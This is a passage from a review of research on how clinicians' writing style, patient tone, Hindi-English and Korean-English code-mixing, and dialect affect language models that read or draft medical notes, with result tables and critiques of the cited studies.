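| BERT, fine-tuned | 73.7 | 59.8 | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 53.4 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o, no example | 49.5 | 47.7 | 42.0 | 50.8 |

BERT's score fell by 13.9 points from reports to notes, and Llama's fell by 8.6. The two models found similar shares of the diseases in the notes (70.7% for BERT and 68.9% for Llama), but 48% of the phrases BERT marked were wrong, compared with 29% for Llama. BERT marked "tumour markers" and "platelets" as diseases, and in a sentence about a haemoglobin of 8.1 and a nutritional disorder, it marked "Hb8" and missed the disorder. A hospital that used this BERT model to count diagnoses would therefore count too many.

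Shimizu and colleagues attribute Llama's advantage to the way it repeats the whole sentence with tags around each disease, whereas BERT labels each token separately. This may help Llama with phrase boundaries, but Llama is also much larger and was trained on far more text, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The comparison between physicians is the most direct evidence on style, because all ten wrote up the same cases. Llama's F1 varied little between physicians, while BERT's varied more and dropped sharply on some physicians' notes. Both models' scores varied more between cases than between physicians, so some of the drop in performance from reports to notes probably comes from unfamiliar diseases. The comparison also can't show the effect of habits that all ten physicians share, such as writing progress notes in more clipped prose than case reports.

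GPT-4o's scores changed little between reports and notes. On the notes, they were about 20 points below the fine-tuned Llama's. Zero-shot scores in BRIDGE were also low, but here the prompt included the annotators' rules and one example, which evidently were not enough to replace training on labelled text.

The "notes → notes" scores are less reliable than the rest. They come from only a fifth of the notes, because the team used the other four-fifths for training. With the same prompt and no example, GPT-4o scored 47.7 on all the notes and 42.0 on that fifth. If the team split the notes at random, the training notes covered the same ten cases as the test notes, which would have made the test easier for the fine-tuned models.

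The biggest limitation is that the physicians wrote the notes for the study. They worked from exam-style cases and knew they were meant to show their usual style. They had no ward round to finish, no previous day's note to copy and no record system filling in a normal examination, so real notes are probably harder for the models. In a check of ten notes, the two annotators also marked exactly the same phrase in only 61 of 87 instances, so some of the models' "errors" are cases where people would also disagree.

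In *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style*, Zhao, Alili and colleagues (2026) also found that content outweighs style, this time with real patients' charts. Ten American hospital doctors each summarised the charts of the same 30 patients. By most standard measures, including ROUGE-L, different doctors' summaries of one patient were more alike than one doctor's summaries of different patients.

The clearest exception was Jaro-Winkler, a measure of matching characters, which gave higher similarity scores to summaries by the same doctor. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it reflects habits such as abbreviations. But the plain Jaro measure showed no reliable difference, and Jaro-Winkler differs only by adding a bonus for texts that start with the same few characters. The result may reflect little more than each doctor's tendency to open summaries in the same way.

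Zhao and colleagues also asked a language model whether pairs of summaries had the same author. Without examples, it was right 45% to 62% of the time, on sets where always answering "different" would score 67%. With 100 labelled pairs and instructions to look at rhythm, narration and sentence structure, it was right 73% of the time on a set where half the pairs had the same author. Doctors have recognisable styles, but a model needs examples and instructions to detect them.

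### Altered tone in patient messages

Most experiments on tone use messages written by patients, or in a patient's voice, rather than clinicians' notes. The two overlap a little, because doctors quote patients and hospitals file online messages in the record. But a patient who writes "I think maybe my chest hurts" is hesitantly reporting a symptom, while a doctor who writes "?cardiac" is noting a possible diagnosis, so results for one kind of text may not hold for the other.

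Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med on health questions from Reddit and invented messages from cancer patients, each with a summary of the patient's record. They made nine altered versions of each text by swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the language hesitant or colourful, adding exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or putting everything in lower or upper case. The alterations were meant to leave the clinical facts unchanged, and none used dialect. Typos and extra spaces, for instance, represented patients with limited English or little experience of computers.

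The models answered each patient's question, and a small Llama model then extracted three decisions from the answer: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers report 225 texts in ten versions with three answers to each version, or 6,750 answers per model, but the two sets add up to only 208 texts after they removed conditions specific to one sex. The answers therefore cover only a couple of hundred patients.

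A model can answer the same text differently each time, so the researchers also reran the original texts and subtracted the changes that occurred by chance. The table shows the remaining changes in the decision about managing at home, in percentage points averaged over the four models. A "wrong" change is one that disagreed with clinicians' answers, which were available for only some of the texts.

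| Alteration | Any change in the decision | Change to managing at home | Wrong change to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
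| Upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Colourful language had the largest effect in every column. With typos, the increase in advice to stay at home was small enough to be due to chance. MIT News' article on the study, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. In the study, that range covers changes in either direction, and the shift towards staying at home was about half as large.

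Overall accuracy did not change, so other answers must have improved enough to offset the harmful ones. Gourabathina and colleagues use this to argue that average accuracy is a poor safety measure, and they are right, because some errors are much more serious than others.

Under most alterations, the models' decisions about seeing a clinician changed more often for female patients, and the models more often wrongly advised women against a visit. With extra spaces, errors were about 7% more common for women than for men. The decision about managing at home changed more often for men, but the models still gave women more wrong advice to stay home. Gaps also appeared when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed. These differences are relevant to unequal care, though no patient acted on this advice.

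In a separate test, the researchers altered exam-style cases and asked for a diagnosis. Accuracy on the written cases fell by 5.2 to 8.7 points, and swapping the patient's gender lowered it almost exactly as much as converting the text to lower case. It is odd that such different changes had such similar effects, and a step common to all the altered versions may account for part of the loss.

### Models compared with clinicians

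*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) includes human answers as well as model answers, because a model that changes its answer when a patient sounds more dramatic may only be copying doctors, if they do the same. Its 800 texts come from 200 originals. The 100 patient messages also appear in gender-swapped, gender-removed, hesitant and colourful versions. The 100 exam-style cases also appear as a conversation between two AI agents and as a model's summary of that conversation. Three medical students from a group of 36, described in the article as clinicians, answered the same three questions about each text.

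On average, the students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models did. The models almost never recommended it and almost always recommended a test or referral. In the earlier study, largely the same models had seemed to recommend home care too often. The instructions may explain the difference, because here each model had to answer yes or no as a physician assigning treatment, whereas before it had written a reply to the patient. If so, how a hospital phrases its request may affect the recommendation more than how the patient writes.

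Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive than people to gender and tone. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one. Mutual information depends heavily on how often a rater says yes. A rater who never changes an answer scores 1 bit, the maximum, if they say yes to half the cases, but only 0.14 if they say yes to 2% of them. Since the models gave nearly the same answer to everyone, they would have scored low even if they had been perfectly consistent, so their low scores are weak evidence that they are more sensitive than people.

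The model-written summaries changed the students' recommendations more than the models' recommendations. Students recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading a summary than after reading the original case, and they agreed with one another less. The summary contained only what the AI "doctor" had asked about, so it may have left out worrying details. The models' recommendations also had less room to change.

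The best comparison is *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, and five models on the same three questions. For each original text, the majority vote of three physicians counted as the correct answer. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, which were milder than before. The colourful versions added "really" or "very", and the hesitant ones added "maybe" or "I think".

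On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. These averages cover four sets of cases, but only two contain patient messages and so have colourful and hesitant versions. On the colourful messages, accuracy was about 5 points lower for the physicians, 10 for GPT-4o and 16 for Qwen2.5 than on the original versions of the same two sets. Comparing them with the four-set averages would overstate these losses as 7, 12 and 19 points. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three questions.

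| | Reddit posts, original | Reddit posts, colourful | Cancer messages, original | Cancer messages, colourful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.1 | 89.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 79.8 | 90.8 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1 | 80.8 | 91.4 | 87.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5 | 64.2 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8 | 71.4 | 89.1 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2 | 61.2 | 83.3 | 67.3 |

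The physicians' answers shifted too, although MIT News reported in 2025 that such changes did not affect clinicians' accuracy. GPT-4o lost about twice as much accuracy as the physicians, and Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost more still. Llama 3.3 lost about as much as the physicians, so only some models were more sensitive than they were. MedGemma improved slightly on the cancer messages.

The true effect of tone on the physicians is probably smaller than 5 points. Their score on the original texts is how often three doctors agreed with their own majority, which is always at least two-thirds of the time. Different doctors read the altered versions, so their score was not inflated in this way.

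Rewriting a message also risks changing its medical content. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) reports that models dropped some medical concepts and added others when they reworded hospital notes, even when instructed to keep the clinical details. To address this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis on the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over all four alterations, Qwen2.5 still lost 13.0 points and DeepSeek-R1 14.2, but GPT-4o lost only 3.6 and Llama 3.3 lost 3.5. The physicians gained 0.8, which means little because the researchers had chosen cases where the physicians' answers were stable.

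Making a message more hesitant pushed models in opposite directions for two patients in the study. One had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. All five models decided against tests for the original message but recommended them for the hesitant version, while the physicians saw no need for tests either time. The other was a cancer patient with a week of pain and difficulty swallowing. The hesitant version changed "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit or a test, though the physicians wanted both. Failing to recommend needed care is more dangerous, but across the study the models erred more often towards unnecessary care.

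None of the models in these three studies is from 2026, and writing style may affect newer models less. The studies also didn't test changes in the tone of doctors' notes, so it is unknown whether a model would respond to "really" in a doctor's "looks really unwell" as it does when a patient uses the word.

### Notes drafted by models

Software increasingly writes health notes as well as processing them. An ambient scribe, for example, records a consultation and drafts the note for the doctor to check. As a result, more of the record reflects the model's own style.

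In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, Arihisa, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) had 35 psychiatrists and 24 internists write first-visit notes in Japanese for two invented patients, one with depression and one with schizophrenia. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and two smaller models wrote notes for the same patients, once in the role of a psychiatrist and once in the role of an internist.

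One internist's note on the second patient lists hallucinations and delusions, difficulty communicating, suspected schizophrenia, and a plan of an antipsychotic with psychosocial support. The models' notes were much longer and more repetitive, and they used a narrower range of words for their length. Turning one physician's note into another's required adding about two to four words for each original word. Turning an internist's note into one a model wrote as a psychiatrist required adding about 50, although a few very short notes probably inflate that average. Turning one model-written note into another required adding less than half a word for each original word.

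Psychiatrists and internists wrote in recognisably different ways, but the role made little difference to the models, whose notes were about equally long in both. Words like "family", "patient" and "symptoms" stood out in the models' notes, while the physicians more often used specific terms such as "suicidal ideation" or the name of a drug.

Arihisa and colleagues found, however, that the models' terms for a depressed state were more varied than the internists', though less varied than the psychiatrists'. The psychiatrists' variety was equivalent to using nine terms equally often, the internists' to four, and the models' to six when writing as psychiatrists and five when writing as internists. The study had only four model notes for each case and role and used a one-paragraph prompt, so it can't show how uniform notes from a well-designed commercial product would be.

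Better prompts can bring a draft closer to a particular doctor's style. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a style guide from 20 of a doctor's summaries and then write summaries for other patients. In blind comparisons, the doctors preferred their own summaries to GPT-4's by 57 votes to 24. They preferred Gemini's summaries to their own by 43 to 35, with 12 undecided, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Early drafts contained invented facts, which the team reduced with stricter instructions.

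Clinicians may also change how they write to suit the software. In the pilot described in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025), a model turned clinicians' rough jottings into SOAP notes. Some clinicians jotted in full sentences, some used symbols and others relied on memory. Many ended up giving the model text that already resembled a finished note, so some of the variation in their writing was lost before the model wrote anything.

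Longer notes don't necessarily contain more information. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) found that the software's notes were longer than the doctors' in most sections but recorded fewer symptoms, partly because doctors did not say their examination findings aloud. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) raises the concern that a model's errors may be more alike from note to note, and harder to notice, than a doctor's. It also describes doctors' own notes as an imperfect baseline, since copying old text forward already spreads mistakes.

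A clinical language model pretrained on a hospital's records from the late 2020s would learn partly from text written by other models. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested an extreme version of this by training successive generations of models on synthetic clinical notes. Rare conditions disappeared from the models' output, and by the third generation their discharge instructions for intensive care patients contained more template language than useful clinical content.

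The later models also became much worse at predicting real clinical text. Their perplexity on it rose more than eightfold, meaning that the probability they gave to each token a clinician had written fell, on average, to less than an eighth of its earlier value. Predictions would probably worsen most for terse or unusual notes, which are furthest from the template. A hospital's archive would also contain many notes written by people, which should slow the decline.

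A model that only reads notes containing model-written text may be affected much less than one trained on them. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examined how padded or overdiagnosed model-written text in records affects a model's summaries of them. For Gemma 4 26B, one of the models tested, the distorted text changed the summaries' similarity scores by about a tenth of a percentage point or less, compared with a neutral rewording. A model also wrote the neutral rewording, so the comparison measures the effect of the distortion, not the effect of replacing doctors' own prose.

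## Notes that use dialect or mix languages

Clinicians in many countries write notes in two languages at once. This is code-mixing, the use of two or more languages within one note or sentence. An Indian doctor might write up the woman in the invented note like this, in Hindi and English, using both Latin letters and Devanagari, the Hindi script:

> Pt ko 3 din se SOB hai, chest pain nahi. पैरों में सूजन. Cr 1.9, metformin band. Kal इको karana hai.

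| Part of the note | How it mixes languages | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pt ko 3 din se SOB hai | Hindi grammar in Latin letters around two English abbreviations | The patient has been short of breath for three days |
| chest pain nahi | An English term followed by the Hindi for "not" | No chest pain |
| पैरों में सूजन | Hindi in Devanagari | Swelling in the legs |
| metformin band | *Band* is Hindi for "stopped" but looks like an English word | Metformin stopped |
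| Kal इको karana hai | इको is the English word "echo" in Devanagari | An echo (heart ultrasound) is due tomorrow |

The Hindi word *kal* can mean yesterday or tomorrow, and only the verb shows that the echo has not happened yet. The English words name the symptom, the drug and the test, but a reader needs the Hindi to know whether the patient has the symptom, whether she still takes the drug and when the test is due. A model that could use only the English would wrongly list chest pain as a symptom and metformin as a current drug.

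### Why mixed text is hard for models

Software for mixed text often begins by labelling the language of each word so that a suitable tool can process it. If it labels the Hindi word *band* ("stopped") as English, the information that the team stopped the metformin is lost. It can also label English words written in Devanagari, such as इको ("echo"), as Hindi. *COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025) is a collection of Hindi-English sentences from news sites, social media and similar sources, and language models tested on it often made this second mistake. Three bilingual annotators each checked about 504,000 words that a Microsoft tool had labelled, and on average changed 19% of the labels. GPT-4o had an F1 of 93, against 74 for the tool. A generative model can also skip this step and work on the whole sentence, which makes labelling errors less important.

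Hindi also has no single standard spelling in Latin letters, so doctors write the same word as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nhi*, and a model may split each spelling into different tokens.

Mixed-language training text is also scarce. People mix languages constantly in chat but seldom in books or encyclopaedias, and hospitals keep their notes confidential. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of code-mixing research, reports that few researchers have directly tested training on mixed text. Most studies measure how well models handle mixed input, and they usually find worse performance, including answers in the wrong language. Even recent medical research can rely on artificial notes. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) used real hospital records for its structured data but generated its English-Hindi notes with a simulator to protect patients' privacy.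 The researchers say their model still needs testing on real bilingual notes.

### How encoders represent Hindi-English text

In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) examined how encoders represent sentences that mix Hindi and English. They assembled 21,139 sentences, largely from social media, each in English, in Hindi written in Devanagari, and in a Hindi-English mixture written in Latin letters. They then checked whether an encoder's representation of a sentence was closer to that of the same sentence in another version than to that of any of ten unrelated sentences. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time.

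The models tested were two general multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, and versions of each with further pretraining on Hindi-English text. The table gives the percentage of correct matches using each model's last layer, averaged over both directions.

| Model | English and Hindi | English and mixed | Hindi and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 54 | 49 | 33 |
| mBERT + mixed text, Latin letters only | 33 | 62 | 27 |
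| mBERT + mixed text, both scripts | 51 | 64 | 49 |
| XLM-R | 57 | 51 | 39 |
| XLM-R + mixed text, Latin letters only | 21 | 69 | 20 |
| XLM-R + mixed text, both scripts | 84 | 90 | 75 |

The general encoders linked mixed sentences to English or Hindi less closely than they linked English to Hindi. Mazumder and colleagues conclude that further pretraining on mixed text strengthens the link between English and the mixture but weakens the one between English and Hindi. Their results suggest that this loss depends heavily on script. Both models trained only on Latin letters lost much of the English-Hindi link, while the XLM-R version trained on both scripts improved on every pair. Averaged over all layers, however, the English-Hindi link fell by 3 and 10 points in the versions trained on both scripts, compared with 13 points in each Latin-only version. A hospital that pretrains a model on mixed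 notes should therefore keep the Devanagari instead of converting everything to Latin letters.

The models also gave the English words in a mixed sentence much more weight than the Hindi ones. In a clinical note, a model could therefore pick up "chest pain" and miss *nahi* ("not"). The study used no medical text, so it did not test this risk.

Mazumder and colleagues added a short training stage that pulls the three versions of each sentence closer together. This stage raised mBERT's score for matching Hindi with mixed text from 33 to 52, but it barely changed the XLM-R version that already had both scripts. It also raised the newer Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B model's score on a combined measure of accuracy and balance from 22 to 80.

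Mixing languages can also help a model. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) tested Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, on factual questions. The model scored 44% in Hindi, 73% in a Hindi-English mixture and 74% in English. Across nine Indian languages, the mixed scores all fell between 72% and 74%, while the scores without mixing ranged from 44% to 64%. The similarity of the mixed scores suggests that the model relied mostly on the English words. This is encouraging for notes that keep their medical terms in English, but factual questions don't test whether a model detects that a drug has been stopped.

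### MedSumm and its invented Hinglish

Ghosh, Acharya and colleagues (*MedSumm*, January 2024) made an early attempt to study code-mixing in medicine. They built a dataset of 3,015 patient queries in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, each with a picture and an English summary. They also designed a system, MedSumm, to write the summaries from the text and the picture together.

GPT-3.5 produced the Hinglish queries by rewriting patients' English posts from an online medical forum, after seeing a few examples. Annotators who checked 80 of the rewritten queries rated the language mixing 3.2 out of 5 on average. The pictures came from an image search and did not show the patients.

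The team fine-tuned five open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with and without the pictures. Medical students led by a doctor then rated some of the summaries. The models captured only 28% to 38% of the medical facts, compared with 88% for the human-annotated summaries. The team credits the pictures with better factual recall and fewer invented details, but the ratings hardly support this, since recall changed by 3 points or less for every model and the rate of invented details rose for four of the five.

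The researchers also didn't test the models on the original English posts, so the experiment cannot show how much of the poor performance came from the Hinglish. All five models are far out of date.

### Real mixed notes from Korea

The best evidence from real notes comes from Korea. *Multifaceted Natural Language Processing Task–Based Evaluation of Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) used 2.45 million outpatient records from Seoul National University Hospital. One line in its sample note is "meloxicam 7.5 mg bid 복용한 hx 있다", meaning that the patient has a history ("hx") of taking meloxicam, a painkiller, twice daily. The drug, dose and abbreviations are in English, and the words for "taken" and "there is" are in Korean.

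Researchers compared four encoders and continued pretraining each on notes from 159,460 patients. They then fine-tuned the encoders on several tasks using notes from 4,000 other patients and tested them on notes from 1,000 more.

| Model | Original training text | Are two records from the same patient? (F1) | Which department wrote the note? (accuracy) | Where is the assessment section? (F1) | Which disease name is hidden? (first guess right) |
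|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 89.1 | 96.8 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| BioBERT | English, medical | 89.3 | 97.4 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| KoBERT | Korean | 78.7 | 95.4 | 76.9 | 46.2 |
| Multilingual BERT | 104 languages | 88.3 | 96.1 | 93.8 | 61.1 |

The English models did well at sorting whole records, probably because English drug names and abbreviations are enough to tell a kidney clinic from a heart clinic. They did badly at marking the exact passage that held the doctor's assessment. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models' vocabularies, which contain so few Korean characters that the tokenizers replaced most Korean words with a single "unknown" marker. Pretraining on over two million Korean notes could not fix this, because the words were replaced before the models processed them.

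Missing words may not be the whole explanation. The assessment task was harder than usual because the researchers had shuffled the sections. When they left the sections in their normal order, KoBERT's score rose to 93.2, but BERT's and BioBERT's fell slightly, to 56.7 and 51.2. Still, BioBERT came first at identifying the department and last at finding the assessment, so choosing a model by a single test is risky.

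The proportion of each language varies by type of note. Hwangbo and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition*, counted 68% Korean words and 24% English in 23,652 nursing notes from Korea's National Cancer Center, with numbers and symbols making up the rest. Children's emergency notes use more Korean, according to *A pediatric emergency prediction model using natural language process*, which reports that doctors in that setting record most complaints and symptoms in Korean. The model's developers chose a Korean medical encoder for this reason.

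Oh and colleagues had four nurses read the cancer centre's notes aloud and transcribed the recordings with an OpenAI speech model. The model often wrote English terms in Korean letters, so that "portable" became 포터블. A Korean nurse could easily read this, but a program searching for "portable" would miss it. About 23% of characters had to change for the transcripts to match the written notes. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to restore the English spellings reduced this to 15%, and applying a dictionary of 1,070 terms before that step reduced it to 8%. Much of the original error evidently came from the choice of script rather than mishearing. The nurses were reading finished notes in a quiet room, so dictation on a ward would probably produce more errors.

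Some developers keep the mix of languages in notes. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, a 2026 Korean study of stroke records, expanded abbreviations such as "HTN" with a hospital dictionary but kept the mixed Korean and English wording. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the hospital's own notes.

### Dialect in general text

Dialect causes some of the same problems within a single language, and it can also indicate who is speaking. Most research concerns African American English, which has its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers.

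*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) tested language models with statements in African American English and standard American English that did not mention race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. The models' explicit statements about African Americans were much more positive than these choices.

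Training methods may contribute to dialect bias. Developers often teach a chatbot what people prefer by using a reward model, which scores draft answers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on average for African American texts, and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user wrote in dialect.

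More recent open models also tend to prefer standard English to African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six of them, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, on 17,479 real tweets and their standard English translations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The models also labelled the sentiment of the tweet and its translation differently in 15% to 53% of the pairs.

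Models can also answer less accurately when questions are written in dialect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports average accuracy drops of 15.5% on social science questions and 18.2% on humanities questions after they were converted to African American English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports losses of 7 to 20 points on a general knowledge test in African American and Singaporean English, using small or older models. But that range counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Its score on those questions cannot rise, so even random changes of answer would look like a loss.

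### Dialect in health questions

There is much less medical evidence. *AI Triage in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, reports that evaluations rarely account for dialect or multilingual input. Existing tests mostly use patients' questions rather than clinical notes.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models on 4,440 questions about whether to seek care, along with questions about salaries and the law. They signalled that a user was Black through a first name, earlier conversations, a direct statement, or rewording the question in African American English. For each question, they measured how far the signal shifted the answer. Shifts from different lists of Black first names were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). Shifts from dialect correlated much less with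 those from the other signals, averaging 0.49 across the three topics.

The models were therefore reacting largely to the wording rather than to a fixed idea of the user's race. The wording may also change the medical content slightly. One reworded question began "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". Because "done" usually marks something completed, the sentence can suggest that the problem is over, even if it is a correct translation. A native speaker reviewed the translations.

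Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, studied the search models that often pick documents for a chatbot to use in its answer. Six models had to find the right doctor's reply to a patient's question among 112,165 replies. All six ranked the right reply lower when the question was in African American English. This held both for 4,999 mainstream English questions that software had reworded into African American English and for 647 questions that patients had written in it themselves. In the reworded set, most of the gap remained after adjusting for differences in vocabulary.

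It is less certain that African American English in particular is the cause. One reworded question begins "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored", which reads partly like scrambled text. The researchers used an automatic classifier to find questions that patients had written in dialect themselves, and one it selected begins "about 2 weeks ago she notice she had a lump". Someone typing in a hurry or writing in a second language could write the same sentence. The search models may handle all non-standard English worse, which would still put many patients at a disadvantage.

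### The patient's words and the author's

Dialect can enter a note through a quotation from the patient or the author's own prose. Suppose a doctor writes, "Pt states 'my chest be hurting.'" In African American English, this "be" means that the pain is recurrent, and the patient may have none at the moment. A model that silently corrected the quotation to "my chest is hurting" would change its meaning to current pain.

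Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, studied how much patients' phrasing matters, though they varied voice and not dialect. They had a Gemini model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one preoccupied with money and work and the other with family and tradition. Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the clinical versions correctly, but 54.6% and 53.1% of the patients' versions. In one case of frontotemporal dementia, "no hallucinations" in the clinical version became "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" in a patient's version. Given the patient's version, most of the models chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations.

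The patients' versions were more than twice as long and usually contained extra medical details, so voice may not explain the whole loss. Telling each model to ignore the patient's style closed only 14% of the gap. Having it first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case halved the gap, but the models invented plausible details when they did this. Doctors already put what patients say into clinical terms when they write a note, so notes should be easier for models than the patients' own accounts.

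Arabic speakers use regional dialects in conversation and a formal variety in most writing, and doctors in Riyadh commonly talk to patients in Arabic and write the notes in English, so a patient's dialect can be lost in the record. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, tested software that transcribes consultations and writes the notes, after fine-tuning it on speech from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Sudan, the Levant and elsewhere. Reviewers rated the accuracy of its notes at 4.53 out of 5 for 40 mainly Arabic consultations and 4.77 for 15 mainly English ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. They did not report scores by dialect, so notes for a patient from Sudan could be less accurate than notes for one from Riyadh without this showing in the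 average.

None of these tests covers dialect in the note writer's own prose, which may be harder for a model to recognise because no quotation marks set it apart, as they do a patient's words. If a nurse writes "pt be dizzy am", meaning that the patient is regularly dizzy in the mornings, a model could easily treat "be" as a typing error and record a single dizzy spell.

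## How model errors lead to unequal care

An error in a model's output can harm a patient once people or other software rely on it. Suppose an Indian doctor writes "amox se rash hua tha", a mix of Hindi and English meaning that amoxicillin caused a rash. A model pretrained mostly on American notes misses the reaction because its training data contained thousands of phrases like "allergic to amoxicillin" and hardly any like this one. The hospital's software fills in the patient's allergy list from the model's output, so the list stays empty. A registry that counts drug reactions then leaves the patient out, a risk score treats the patient as having no reaction, and the prescribing system gives no warning when another doctor orders amoxicillin.

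### What a registry would count

Suppose 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals have a drug reaction recorded in their notes. The model finds 85% of them at the first hospital, where doctors write much like those in its training text, and 65% at the second. The lower figure is realistic, since GatorTron's recall on the Pakistani notes was 0.64 after fine-tuning on American ones. A registry built from the model's output would list 850 patients at the first hospital and 650 at the second, so the second would appear to have 24% fewer reactions. If 10,000 patients at each hospital had taken the drug, the reaction rate would appear to be 8.5% at the first and 6.5% at the second, when the true rate at both is 10%.

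The model will also mark some patients who never had a reaction, for instance because a note mentions their mother's allergy. In this example, it does this to 150 patients at each hospital.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a reaction in their notes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Found by the model | 850 | 650 |
| Wrongly marked | 150 | 150 |
| Raw registry count | 1,000 | 800 |
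| Precision | 0.85 | 0.8125 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Patients missed | 150 | 350 |

A hospital that has measured its precision and recall can correct its count by multiplying it by precision, which removes the false entries, and dividing by recall, which adds back the missed ones. That gives 1,000 × 0.85 / 0.85 = 1,000 at the first hospital and 800 × 0.8125 / 0.65 = 1,000 at the second. The first hospital's raw count was correct only because its false and missed entries cancelled out.

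The corrected count depends on how accurately recall was measured. If the second hospital estimated its recall from 100 known cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 74%, which would put the corrected count between about 870 and 1,170. An average recall can also hide differences within a hospital. Suppose half of the second hospital's 1,000 patients have notes in English, where recall is 75%, and half have mixed notes, where it is 55%. Dividing each group's detected count by the average recall of 65% gives 577 and 423 patients. The total is right, but the patients with mixed notes still appear to have fewer reactions.

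Even a perfect correction shows only that about 350 people are missing from the second hospital's list, not who they are. It doesn't change any patient's record, so a doctor who prescribes amoxicillin to one of them still gets no warning.

Scores that combine several findings can widen the gap. Suppose a hospital offers home visits to patients with at least three of four conditions on record, and a patient has all four. If the model has an 85% chance of finding each condition, independently of the others, the patient qualifies 89% of the time. At 65%, the patient qualifies only 56% of the time, so a 20-point gap in finding each condition becomes a 33-point gap in qualifying for visits. The gap would stay closer to 20 points if the model tended to miss all four conditions together, as it might with one doctor's unusual notes.

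### Associations learned from hospital notes

A model can also work differently for different patients even when every note is in English. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) took SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific papers, and pretrained it further on MIMIC-III notes. They gave both versions sentences such as "this is a 45 yo [blank] with a pmh of diabetes" ("pmh" means past medical history) and measured how much the condition changed the probability of male and female words in the blank.

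SciBERT showed reliable differences between men and women in two of eight topics. The version trained on notes showed them in seven, and it associated all seven more with men. Hypertension is about equally common in men and women, but 56% of the MIMIC-III patients with it were men, and the model had picked up that imbalance. But the model also associated mental illness with men, although 52% of the hospital's patients with it were women.

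In the paper's opening example, SciBERT completed a sentence about a violent patient with "sent to hospital" if the patient was white and "sent to prison" if the patient was black. SciBERT had not yet been trained on any clinical notes, so the example is not evidence of what a model learns from clinicians.

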